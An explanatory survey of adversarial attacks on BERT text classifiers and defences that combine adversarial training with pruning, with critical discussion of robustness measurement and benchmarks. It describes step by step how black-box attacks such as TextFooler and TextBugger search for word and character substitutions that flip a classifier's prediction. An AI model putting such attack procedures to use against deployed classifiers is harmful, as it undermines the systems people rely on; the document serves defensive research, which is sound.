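# Adversarial training combined with pruning as a defence against adversarial text

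## Text attacks, adversarial training and pruning

Researchers have combined adversarial training and pruning to defend language models against adversarial text. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong but a human reader would still give the original answer. Adversarial training exposes a model to such examples while it learns. Pruning, which began as a way to make neural networks smaller, removes parts of the model or of its input.

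Researchers tested most of the combined methods in 2022 and 2023, on text classifiers built from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its common "base" version has about 110 million parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Current chat models are far larger. To build a BERT classifier, a developer starts with the weights that Google produced by pre-training on general text, then fine-tunes them by training a little longer on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative.

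### One review, three levels of attack

Attacks also often target film reviews. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked the review in the first row below. The other rows show the same review after an attack at each level that Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) distinguish in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*.

| Level | What the attacker does | The review |
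|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality. |
| Character | Misspells words | The characters, cast in impossibly contr1ved situations, are totaly estranged from reality. |
| Word | Substitutes words | The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality. |
| Sentence | Paraphrases, or adds whole sentences | These people live through events so contrived that they have lost all touch with reality. |

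The word-level version is a real attack that flipped the prediction of a recurrent neural network, an older design than BERT. The character- and sentence-level versions are illustrations.

Work on adversarial examples began with images, where an attacker can add noise to the pixels that nobody will see. In text, however, Wang and colleagues point out that readers notice a changed letter, and that inserting "not" before "happy" reverses the meaning of a review. Attackers therefore use proxy measures to limit their changes. For character-level attacks, the usual proxy is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that separate two strings ("Hello" and "Helo" are one apart). For word-level attacks, it is the share of words changed, together with a similarity score from a separate model that turns sentences into vectors.

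These proxies can miss changes in meaning. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered film reviews, the labels agreed in 92% of cases, so perhaps one alteration in twelve changed how people read the review. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) respond to this weakness of word substitution by returning to typos, which preserve meaning more easily. Their character-level attack, Charmer, succeeded on more than 95% of attempted inputs against both BERT and the much larger Llama 2. Spelling correctors stopped it only when strict rules limited which typos the attacker could make. Relaxing a single rule could raise the success rate from 0.96% to 98.09%.

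### How a word-substitution attack searches

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, swaps words for synonyms until the classifier's prediction changes. It is a black-box attack, meaning the attacker can submit texts and see the classifier's scores but has no access to its weights or training data.

1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened review, and records how far the score of the correct label falls. If a deletion flips the label by itself, the rise in the wrong label's score counts too. Function words such as "the" and "when" drop out of the list.
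2. **Collect substitutes.** For the top-ranked word the program takes up to 50 of the nearest synonyms, from a set of word vectors built for that purpose, and keeps those with the same part of speech.
3. **Query the model.** It puts each substitute into the sentence, discards any version that has drifted too far from the original in meaning, and submits the rest to the classifier.
4. **Stop or continue.** If some version flips the label, the program returns the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that hurt the correct label's score most and returns to step 2 with the next word.

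The review above ended with three of its twelve words replaced, so at least two rounds had passed without a flip.

Most of the attack's effect comes from how it ranks words. On short film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The search takes about 166 queries for a review of 20 words and 1,134 for one of 215.

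Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) published TextBugger a year earlier. It ranks words in a similar way, then tries five "bugs" on each. For example, it changes "foolish" to "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh" or "fo0lish", or replaces the whole word with "silly". It keeps the bug that lowers the correct label's score most. The misspellings work because a classifier with a fixed dictionary maps every string missing from its dictionary to the same uninformative vector.

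BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), replaces a word with one that a second copy of BERT predicts for that position in the sentence, instead of choosing from a synonym list. BERT's predictions do not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the program has to remove the antonyms using a dictionary.

By choosing substitutes that fit the context, BERT-Attack needed fewer queries than TextFooler. On long film reviews from IMDB, it reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, using 454 queries per review. TextFooler reduced it to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, using 1,134 queries. The three programs became a common set of tests for defences. For instance, *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022) used all three and reported accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that the classifier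 still gets right after the attacker has tried to change the answer.

### Adversarial training

The obvious defence is to run the attack on the training set and add the successful examples, correctly labelled, to the training data. When Jin and colleagues tried this, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The gains are small, probably because there are too many possible variants to train on. If each of the twelve words in the review had five acceptable substitutes, the review would have 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, versions. A training set can include only a few of them, and the attacker searches again against the retrained model.

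A more general approach came from work on images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input drawn from the data D, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ, no larger than the limit ε, that raises the loss most. The outer part is the defence, which chooses the weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the worst-case perturbation of an input does not fool the model, no other permitted perturbation of that input can.

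That guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside the limit, and it depends on an inner maximum that nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds a perturbation in several small steps. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that attacks of this kind would rarely find a perturbation with a much higher loss.

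PGD works by moving its input by small amounts in any direction. This is impossible with words, since no word lies halfway between "contrived" and "engineered", for example. But a language model first converts each word or word fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in BERT-base), and there is a halfway point between two embeddings. Text defences therefore usually perturb the embeddings rather than the words. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) give a second reason in *FreeLB*. Whether replacing a word preserves the label depends on context, so without human checks, a program cannot guarantee that the new training example is labelled correctly.

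Zhu and colleagues also call an attacker who can alter embeddings strictly stronger than one who can only alter text, because the first can change embeddings in ways that no rewording could. That claim seems too strong for real attacks.

 

The perturbation can point in any direction, but it must stay within a small distance of the original embedding, and a synonym's embedding may lie well outside that limit.

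A single PGD step looks like this:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

The gradient g gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, α is the step size, and Π scales the new perturbation back to the limit if its length exceeds it. *PlugAT* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a defence for BERT classifiers, used a step size of 0.03 and a limit of 0.1. In a simplified example with two numbers instead of several thousand, the perturbation is (0.06, 0.06), with a length of about 0.085, and the gradient is (3, 4). The gradient's length is 5, so dividing by 5 and multiplying by 0.03 gives a step of (0.018, 0.024). The new perturbation is (0.078, 0.084), whose length of about 0.115 exceeds the limit. Scaling it back to length 0.1 gives roughly (0.068, 0.073). The program then computes a new gradient there and repeats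 the process.

Each step takes one forward and backward pass through the whole network. With three steps, PGD training uses three passes to build the perturbation and a fourth to update the weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses one pass in total. FreeLB avoids the fourth pass by computing the weight gradients in the same backward passes as the embedding gradients, which adds almost no computation. It averages the weight gradients from all three steps and updates the weights once at the end, so the model learns from three perturbed versions of each text instead of only the last.

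Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training with FreeLB still takes several times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. They aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and FreeLB raised BERT-base's score from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They measured robustness as the rise in loss close to an input's embeddings, which is quite different from measuring resistance to TextFooler. Later work used FreeLB as a defence against text attacks.

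### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. A mask m of zeros and ones marks which weights to keep, and the pruned model uses the weights m ⊙ θ, where θ holds the trained weights and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. For example, if θ is (0.8, −0.02, 0.3, −0.6, 0.05), the mask (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) sets the second and fifth weights to zero. This removes two of the five weights, so the sparsity is 40%.

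That mask removes the weights closest to zero, as in magnitude pruning. The rationale given in *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning* (2024) is that a large weight marks a strong connection between neurons and so probably matters more to the network's behaviour. Magnitude takes little compute to measure but is only a proxy for importance. Other methods rank components by saliency, an estimate of how much the loss would change if a component were removed. With any of these methods, the network usually needs retraining after pruning. The procedure in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) trains the network, removes every weight below a threshold, and retrains the remaining weights. Without this retraining, accuracy drops markedly.

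Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. This allows precise selection, but the matrices keep their shape, with zeros scattered through them, so ordinary hardware gains little speed. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or whole attention heads, which determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words. It leaves smaller matrices that run faster, but removing a head also removes anything useful in it. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a mask that marks which heads to keep needs only 144 entries. A mask can also apply to the input and drop some of the words before the model processes them.

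Pruning normally comes after training, but Frankle and Carbin argue in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) that a large network contains sparse subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that reach comparable accuracy when trained on their own. The standard method for finding them is iterative magnitude pruning, which means training the network, removing some of the smallest weights, resetting the rest to their starting values and repeating. Removing a fifth of the remaining weights each round leaves about 11% after ten rounds. A ticket consists of both the mask, which marks the weights that are kept, and their starting values. For BERT, the starting values are the pre-trained weights.

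In their work on robust tickets, Zheng and colleagues cite earlier studies that found winning tickets in BERT at sparsities from 40% to 90%. But they also cite evidence that, with structured pruning, randomly chosen subnetworks did about as well after fine-tuning as the winning tickets. In *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report much evidence for the hypothesis but list efficiency and scale as open problems, and note that the field has no agreed experimental set-up.

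### Two opposed expectations

What should pruning do to a model under attack? One expectation is that it helps. Fine-tuning on film reviews can leave a classifier leaning on a few words, and TextFooler's ranking step finds exactly those. Zheng and colleagues suggest that some of BERT's weights contribute nothing to accuracy yet harm robustness. If so, removing them would take away something that attacks exploit, and a "robust ticket", a subnetwork that resists attacks better than the full model once fine-tuned, should exist. (Pruning against planted backdoors answers a different threat, in which the attacker has tampered with the training data or the model beforehand so that a chosen trigger sets off the error.)

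Pruning might instead remove knowledge the model needs to recognise synonyms. A classifier may have seen "contrived" in hundreds of bad reviews during training and "engineered" in none. To treat the two alike, it must rely on what it learned about the words in pre-training. The weights that store this knowledge may have little effect on the score on an ordinary test set, where reviewers use the usual vocabulary. This would fit results on images, where Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, because it must draw a more complicated boundary between classes.

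Under both expectations, many weights can be removed with little loss of clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered test inputs. They differ on what those weights do when the input is adversarial. A weight's size doesn't show which expectation is right, since a small weight could make the model easier to attack or could encode rarely used vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues therefore reject magnitude as a guide to robustness and choose their pruning mask by its effect on the adversarial loss.

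## How robustness is measured

The two expectations predict different scores under attack, so choosing between them depends on how researchers measure those scores. The same BERT classifier can look fragile or fairly robust depending on the attacker's rules, the test sample and how the classifier returns its answers.

### Four measures

Besides clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, researchers usually report two measures. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the classifier to misclassify. The attacker skips inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. The query count is the average number of texts the attacker submits to the classifier for each input.

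Zheng and colleagues give all four for their robust ticket. On IMDB film reviews it had a clean accuracy of 93.8%, and under TextFooler it kept 55.6%. In a sample of 500 reviews, that would mean 469 right answers before the attack and 278 after it, so the attack flipped 191 of the 469 reviews it attempted:

$$\frac{93.8-55.6}{93.8}=\frac{191}{469}=40.7\%$$

Published rates can differ from this formula's result by a few tenths of a percentage point, because researchers often measure clean accuracy on the whole test set but run the much slower attacks on a sample.

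The attack success rate is hard to interpret without clean accuracy, because dividing by clean accuracy can make a poor classifier look robust. A classifier that is right on 50% of ordinary texts and 40% of attacked ones has an attack success rate of 20%. One that falls from 94% to 60% has a rate of 36%, although it is right far more often in both conditions.

Robustness is also measured by counting the queries an attack makes to the model. TextFooler used 1,988 queries per review against the robust ticket and 1,210 against ordinary BERT. Part of that rise duplicates what accuracy under attack already measures, because a failed attack tries all the words it is allowed to change before it gives up. The two measures can also rank defences differently. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark of text defences, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested RanMASK, which hides random words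 and averages the predictions over many copies of a text. On IMDB, it raised TextFooler's queries from 488 to 1,493, but accuracy under attack only from 10.3% to 22.0%. A version of FreeLB took fewer queries to attack (1,026) but kept 45.3% accuracy.

### What the attacker may do

The score depends heavily on how far TextFooler may depart from the original text. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate whether TextFooler's changes preserved a text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, below their proposed pass mark of 4. In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike", so a classifier that labels the new version negative is arguably correct.

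This is a harder test than Jin and colleagues' comparison of labels, because a text's meaning can change while its label stays the same.

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but raised its similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, although the models under attack had not changed. Wang and colleagues got a similar drop by training a detector to recognise altered text and letting attackers use only versions that the detector rated more likely to be normal than altered. On short film reviews, this cut TextFooler's success rate from 80.4% to 39.8% and BERT-Attack's from 84.7% to 15.4%.

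A robustness score measured under the usual loose limits on how an attack may alter text probably understates how well a model handles altered text that still means the same thing. This matters less when comparing two defences under identical limits, although one could still score higher because it does better on text whose meaning the attack has changed.

Li and colleagues tried to set standard limits on attacks. Their attackers had to keep a similarity score of at least 0.84 and could try at most 50 substitutes per word. They could change up to 30% of the words in an article from AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, and up to 10% in an IMDB review. The articles average 44 words and the reviews 208, so this allows about 13 changes in an article and 21 in a review. The number of queries was limited to 50 times the number of words, or roughly 2,200 for an average article.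 Li and colleagues argue that almost no model could keep a high accuracy without a query limit.

Defences were also barred from seeing the attacker's synonym list. Several earlier defences had trained on the same list that the attacker used. A defence called SAFER kept 46.6% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler with the shared list, but 31.8% with its own. Real attackers do not reveal their synonyms in advance, so the lower figure is more useful.

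### Old examples, live attacks and adaptive attacks

Researchers can test a defence by attacking the defended model directly, querying it at every step. They can also collect adversarial examples made against an ordinary BERT and submit those to the defended model. The second test needs less computation but can give a badly wrong estimate of robustness.

Wang and colleagues ran both tests on back translation, a defence that translates each input into another language and back before it reaches the classifier. TextFooler had reduced plain BERT's accuracy to 36.2% on SST-2, a set of short film-review texts. Back-translating those adversarial examples raised accuracy to 76.6%, but when TextFooler attacked the translator and classifier together, accuracy was 36.0%, no better than without the defence. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the translator, which is itself a neural network that a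 live attack can exploit.

The two papers on robust tickets avoid this mistake. Both give a separate query count for each defence, which indicates that the attacks ran live against every model. In the later paper, *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) look for the subnetwork early in adversarial training to save time.

A live attack still follows a standard recipe, whereas an adaptive attacker would redesign it around the particular defence. Wang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on their own defence, which swaps random synonyms into suspicious inputs. Because the random swaps make the classifier's scores vary, the attacker submitted five randomised versions of each candidate text and averaged the scores. Accuracy under TextFooler fell from 72.3% to 65.8% on SST-2 and from 89.2% to 87.3% on IMDB, which they consider a limited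 drop. Five is a small number to average over, though, and an attacker who used more versions might reduce accuracy further.

An attack can also fail because it gets no useful feedback. Li and colleagues showed this with SAFER, which classifies many randomly altered copies of each text and combines the results. With the same underlying classifier, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it returned the average of the copies' scores and 78.6% when it returned each label's share of the copies' votes. The votes are almost unanimous, so swapping one word rarely changes the result, and TextFooler gets no indication of which substitutes bring it closer to changing the predicted label. Li and colleagues think voting is a real obstacle for attackers, but they recommend averaged scores for research because no effective attack on voting has been published and the comparison may be unfair.

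### Sampling error and the choice of sparsity

An attack can take a thousand queries or more per text, so researchers usually attack a few hundred texts. Both ticket papers used 500 IMDB reviews. For an accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen texts, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 500 texts and an accuracy under attack of 30%, the 95% margin of error is ±4.0 percentage points. Quadrupling the sample to 2,000 texts would halve the margin.

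The difference between two models' scores has a wider margin of error than either score alone. On 500 AG News articles, Xi and colleagues measured 41.0% for their early ticket under TextFooler and 36.8% for PGD training, a gap of 4.2 points, or 21 articles. If the two scores came from independent samples, the margin of error on their difference would be about 6 points, so the gap could be due to chance. If both models faced the same 500 articles, a paired test could be more precise, but it would require the number of articles on which exactly one of the two models failed.

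Zheng and colleagues repeated the training five times with different random seeds, which reduces the effect of chance in training but doesn't correct for a sample of texts that happens to be easy.

Reporting the best of several results adds another error, always upward. Zheng and colleagues pruned their tickets to sparsities between 10% and 90% and reported the one with the best robustness. Suppose they tested nine levels, each on its own 500 texts, and every level had a true accuracy under attack of 30%. The scores would vary by chance, and the highest would on average be about 33%. Testing every level on the same texts would reduce this bias, because the scores would then rise and fall together.

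The standard way to avoid bias when choosing a sparsity level is to choose it on one set of texts and test the chosen network on another. Zheng and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training data for development but do not say whether they used it to choose the sparsity. They also tested the ordinary winning ticket at the sparsity that suited the robust one, rather than at its own best level.

On IMDB, the paper's ticket beat the best rival defence by 23 points under TextFooler, far more than selecting the best of nine levels could produce. On AG News, the lead was 3.4 points. With 1,000 articles and nine equally robust levels, selection could account for about 2 of those points in the worst case.

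### One classifier, three scores

All three studies in the table below fine-tuned BERT-base on AG News without any defence. Their clean accuracies are within 0.2 points of each other, but their accuracies under attack differ widely.

| Study | Test texts | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2021) | 1,000 | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
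| Zheng and colleagues (2022) | 1,000 | 94.7% | 14.9% | 41.5% | 3.8% |
| Xi and colleagues (2022) | 500 | 94.6% | 28.6% | 45.2% | 17.6% |

Under TextFooler, plain BERT scored 14.9% in the robust-ticket paper and 28.6% in the early-ticket paper, although Rui Zheng worked on both. The gap of nearly 14 points is too large to be sampling error, which could explain 4 or 5 points. Both teams ran TextFooler with the default settings of the same software library, but BERT was fine-tuned for three passes through the training data in the robust-ticket paper and ten in the early-ticket paper. Longer training may have made the classifier harder to attack, though neither paper isolates the effect.

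Attack settings explain more of the differences in the other columns. Li and colleagues let TextBugger choose from up to 50 synonyms per word, compared with five "bugs" in the original program, and BERT did worst against TextBugger in their study. They also required BERT-Attack to keep a similarity of at least 0.84, while Xi and colleagues required only 0.2, and BERT did best against BERT-Attack in Li and colleagues' study. No single correction factor can convert one study's scores into another's, because even the strongest attack differs between studies.

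Comparing scores across papers can therefore hide a defence's benefit. Zheng and colleagues' robust ticket scored 28.5% on AG News under TextFooler, almost the same as the undefended BERT in the early-ticket paper. Comparing each defence with the baseline in its own paper is better, but the gain over that baseline also differs between papers. When Xi and colleagues re-ran the robust-ticket method, it scored 35.2%, which was 6.6 points above their plain BERT, compared with a gain of 13.6 points in the original paper.

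The rival defences in a comparison can vary just as much. In tests on AG News, Li and colleagues raised FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8% just by removing the limit on the size of its perturbations. Also taking 30 gradient steps raised it to 51.5%, with a clean accuracy of 95.1%. They call this version FreeLB++. It came out a year before the two ticket papers, but neither paper compares its tickets with FreeLB++. A ticket that beats FreeLB may therefore not have beaten the best adversarial training available at the time.

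### Which attacks the tickets faced

Both ticket papers used only TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, so they covered changes to words and characters but no sentence-level attack.

For ordinary BERT, paraphrase seems to be a weaker threat than synonyms. Wang and colleagues attacked BERT on SST-2 with SCPN, which rewrites sentences in a different grammatical form, and it still scored 71.8%, about twice its score under TextFooler. But they had to discard many of SCPN's rewrites because they changed the meaning, so a better paraphraser might do more damage. A pruned model could also respond differently from BERT. Both ticket methods choose what to keep by testing the model on small perturbations of its embeddings, whereas a paraphrase can change the order and number of words as well as the words themselves.

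All three attacks in the ticket papers are also black-box. A white-box attacker, who has the weights and the pruning mask, could compute directly which substitutions raise the loss most. Testing against such an attacker would help show whether a pruned model resists altered text or just gives TextFooler poor feedback, as SAFER did by taking a vote among its copies.

### A broader benchmark in 2025

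In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) extended the earlier benchmark to more tasks and newer defences. They tested eight defences, including one of their own, on six datasets covering film reviews, paraphrase detection, inference between sentences and common-sense questions. Their main models were BERT and two successors of similar size, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They also tested BGE-M3, a newer model with 567 million parameters. They attacked every text in the test sets, which reduced the margin of sampling error on SST-2 to about 2 points.

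The benchmark does little to fill the gaps left by the ticket papers. None of its eight defences involves pruning, and its only attacks are TextFooler and TextBugger. Wang and Lin explain that TextAttack, the software library they used, includes no attacks developed after 2020. They also left out generative models after trials in which Llama 3 and Phi-3 did worse than the BERT-size models on unaltered texts.

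Their results are discouraging for adversarial training. For BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler, accuracy was 6.6% without a defence, 8.6% with FreeLB and 8.7% with PGD. For RoBERTa, FreeLB slightly lowered accuracy. Training RoBERTa on SST-2 with PGD also took them 6.3 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, FreeLB had raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler by 9.4 points, and in Xi and colleagues' tests by 11.5.

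Temperature scaling performed best and was much faster, adding about a tenth to the training time. A classifier produces a raw score for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant, here 10, during training. With two classes and raw scores of 4 and 0, the classifier would normally give the first class a probability of 98%. After the division it gives 60%, so the loss stays high and training continues to push the scores apart. BERT trained with temperature scaling kept 41.6% accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler.

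Wang and Lin's variant, TTSO++, raises the temperature when the classifier is unsure, and kept 43.3%. With their settings and two classes, the temperature can only move between 10 and about 10.35. The gain of 1.6 points is within the sampling margin, although TTSO++ beat the fixed temperature in all 24 comparisons on the review, paraphrase and inference tasks.

The gain from temperature scaling is large enough to be somewhat suspicious. Wang and Lin cite a warning from Raina and colleagues about an "illusion of robustness", in which an extremely confident classifier looks robust only because its probabilities barely move when the attacker changes a word. They credit temperature scaling with correcting that problem. But training that pushes raw scores far apart could also cause it, if the classifier then runs without dividing them by the temperature. An attacker could check by rescaling the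 scores until small changes show up again. The benchmark ran TextFooler and TextBugger with their default settings, which don't include that check.

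## What pruning does to robustness on its own

Judging what a combined defence adds requires knowing what pruning does without adversarial training. Much of the evidence on this concerns robustness to dataset bias rather than to adversarial attacks. Researchers often test pruned models on a fixed set of texts for which a rule of thumb that worked on the training data gives the wrong answer. Unlike TextFooler, these tests do not search for the weak points of the particular model, so a model could do well on them and still be easy to attack.

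### Pruned BERT and dataset bias

*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT-base with smaller versions of it on three tasks, but looked only at dataset bias. Two concurrent studies, one by Xu and colleagues (2021), tested compressed models against attacks such as TextFooler.

One of their tasks was MNLI, in which a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a second sentence that repeats the words of the first usually follows from it, so a classifier can score well by looking for shared words. The team therefore also tested on HANS, which contains 30,000 artificial sentence pairs on which that shortcut fails. An example would be "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which share every word although neither implies the other.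 Random guessing would score about 50% on HANS.

The other two tasks had similar trick tests. In FEVER, the classifier checks a claim against evidence, and the trick test removes clues in the wording of the claim. In QQP, the classifier decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and the trick test, PAWS, has pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

The team removed the smallest weights during fine-tuning until each model reached its target sparsity. They trained every model for five passes through the training data and averaged the scores over three runs.

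| Sparsity | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER trick test | QQP | PAWS (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.2% | 59.8% | 86.2% | 58.9% | 90.9% | 48.9% |
| 20% | 84.4% | 55.5% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 90.7% | 47.2% |
| 40% | 84.0% | 54.7% | 86.4% | 57.2% | 90.5% | 46.6% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 52.8% | 86.3% | 56.9% | 90.2% | 45.9% |
| 70% | 81.8% | 52.2% | 85.9% | 56.6% | 89.5% | 45.4% |

At 60% sparsity, accuracy had fallen by less than a point on MNLI and by seven points on HANS. To compare such losses, Du and colleagues divide the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the trick test by ordinary accuracy. On MNLI this gives (84.2 − 59.8)/84.2, or 0.290, for full BERT and 0.367 for the 60% sparse model, which is 1.27 times as large. The pruned model's figure was larger than full BERT's for every task at every sparsity level. The measure becomes less useful at high sparsity. Between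 60% and 70% it falls slightly on MNLI, although both scores got worse, because HANS accuracy was already close to chance.

Some of these drops are too small to interpret. The FEVER trick test in the table has 712 items, so each score has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, and pruning never lowered a score by more than 2.3 points. HANS and the Wikipedia version of PAWS are large enough to rule out that kind of error.

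These results don't rule out luck in training. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy and colleagues, who also created HANS, found large differences in generalisation between BERT classifiers with similar ordinary scores. The scores here average only three runs, and every pruned model is compared with the same 59.8% for full BERT. If full BERT's three runs happened to go well, pruning would look more harmful than it is. Oddly, too, more than half of the loss on HANS came from removing the first 20% of weights, those closest to zero, which slightly raised accuracy on MNLI. Still, the trick-test scores fell on all three tasks, and structured pruning gave a similar result. When the team removed 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads in three different ways, accuracy on MNLI stayed within 0.2 points of full BERT's, but accuracy on HANS fell to between 53.7% and 55.5%.

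Other ways of shrinking BERT did no better. DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter model trained to imitate BERT, scored 51.2% on HANS, compared with 54.7% for the pruned model of about the same size.

### Do pruned models rely more on shortcuts?

Du and colleagues think pruned models overfit the easy examples, which shortcuts can solve. They split MNLI's test examples into easy and hard. At 40% sparsity the classifier got 91.0% of the easy examples right and 74.9% of the hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. At 85% sparsity the gap was 22.7 points.

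This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it. Any classifier that gets worse will probably fail on hard examples first, whether or not it uses shortcuts. Another possibility is that pruning discards knowledge of language that the hard examples require. The comparison also has no unpruned model, since its lowest sparsity is 20%. Its highest sparsity is above 70%, the level at which the team stopped its main tests because training became unstable.

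Their remedy provides better evidence, since it acts on the supposed cause. They first record each training example's loss in five pruned models of different sparsity. An example whose loss hardly varies counts as easy. Full BERT then serves as a teacher whose probabilities the pruned model learns to match, but with less confidence on the easy examples. If the teacher gives class *j* the probability *p<sub>j</sub>*, the pruned model learns from

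$$s_j=\frac{p_j^{\,d}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,d}}$$

where *d* is 1 for the hardest example and, on MNLI, 0.5 for the easiest. With *d* at 0.5, a teacher's probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% become about 83%, 8% and 8%. The pruned model therefore has less reason to become very sure of an answer that a shortcut could supply.

At 40% sparsity, this raised accuracy on HANS from 54.7% to 58.6% without lowering accuracy on MNLI. With an unmodified teacher, HANS accuracy rose to 56.2%, so part of the gain came from simply having a teacher. The pruned model was also more accurate than full BERT on the FEVER tests designed to trick models, though full BERT had not received the same treatment.

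### A more favourable result from the same model

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, also pruned BERT-base and tested it on the same three tasks, but pruning did much less harm. With ordinary training, their subnetworks kept 95% of full BERT's ordinary performance at up to 70% sparsity and did slightly better than full BERT on HANS and PAWS.

Part of the disagreement comes from different ways of measuring sparsity. Liu and colleagues measure it against the 84 million weights in BERT's main layers, excluding the embeddings. Du and colleagues measure it against the whole model, and by that measure Liu and colleagues' 70% is about 53%.

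Training time probably matters more. Liu and colleagues trained their subnetworks for longer than full BERT because good subnetworks take longer to find at high sparsity. Du and colleagues trained every model for the same time, noting that longer training can improve scores on trick tests. The small gain that Liu and colleagues saw with ordinary training could therefore come entirely from the extra training.

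Changing the loss produced larger gains. The method adds a deliberately simple second model that uses only shortcut features, such as how many words two sentences share. During training, it multiplies this model's probabilities by the main model's, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes the loss from the result. For example, if there are two classes and the main model gives each 50%, its loss alone would be 0.69. If the shortcut model gives the correct class 90%, the combined probability is also 90% and the loss falls to 0.11, so the main model learns little from the example. If the shortcut model gives the correct class only 10%, the loss rises to 2.30 and the main model learns a lot.

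In one experiment, Liu and colleagues froze the weights of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT and trained only the mask. Each weight had a trainable score and stayed in the network if its score was above a threshold. When the mask was trained with the new loss, the resulting subnetworks beat full BERT on the trick tests. The biased classifier therefore already contained a less biased one, which could be obtained by removing weights without changing the rest.

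At least for dataset bias, this supports the first of the two expectations about pruning, that some weights do harm and removing them helps. But the clear gains came when the loss penalised reliance on shortcuts. The subnetworks did poorly at 90% sparsity.

### Texts on which pruned and unpruned models disagree

An average can hide which answers pruning changed. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) trained 30 unpruned copies of each classifier and 30 pruned copies for every combination of eight pruning methods and five sparsity levels. They counted a text as a disagreement if the pruned copies' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned copies. Comparing the most common answers filters out much of the variation between training runs.

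With half of BERT's weights removed, the two groups disagreed on 9% to 13% of IMDB reviews, depending on the pruning method. For a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, they disagreed on 3% to 5%. At 99% sparsity, several methods brought BERT to 50%, which would be expected if it gave every review the same label.

Tropeano and colleagues report that pruning lowers accuracy far more on the texts where the two groups disagree than on average. This is largely true by definition. The two groups give the same answer on all the other texts, so any change in the accuracy of the majority answer must come from the disagreements. If the groups disagree on a tenth of the texts and overall accuracy falls by 2 points, accuracy on that tenth must fall by 20 points.

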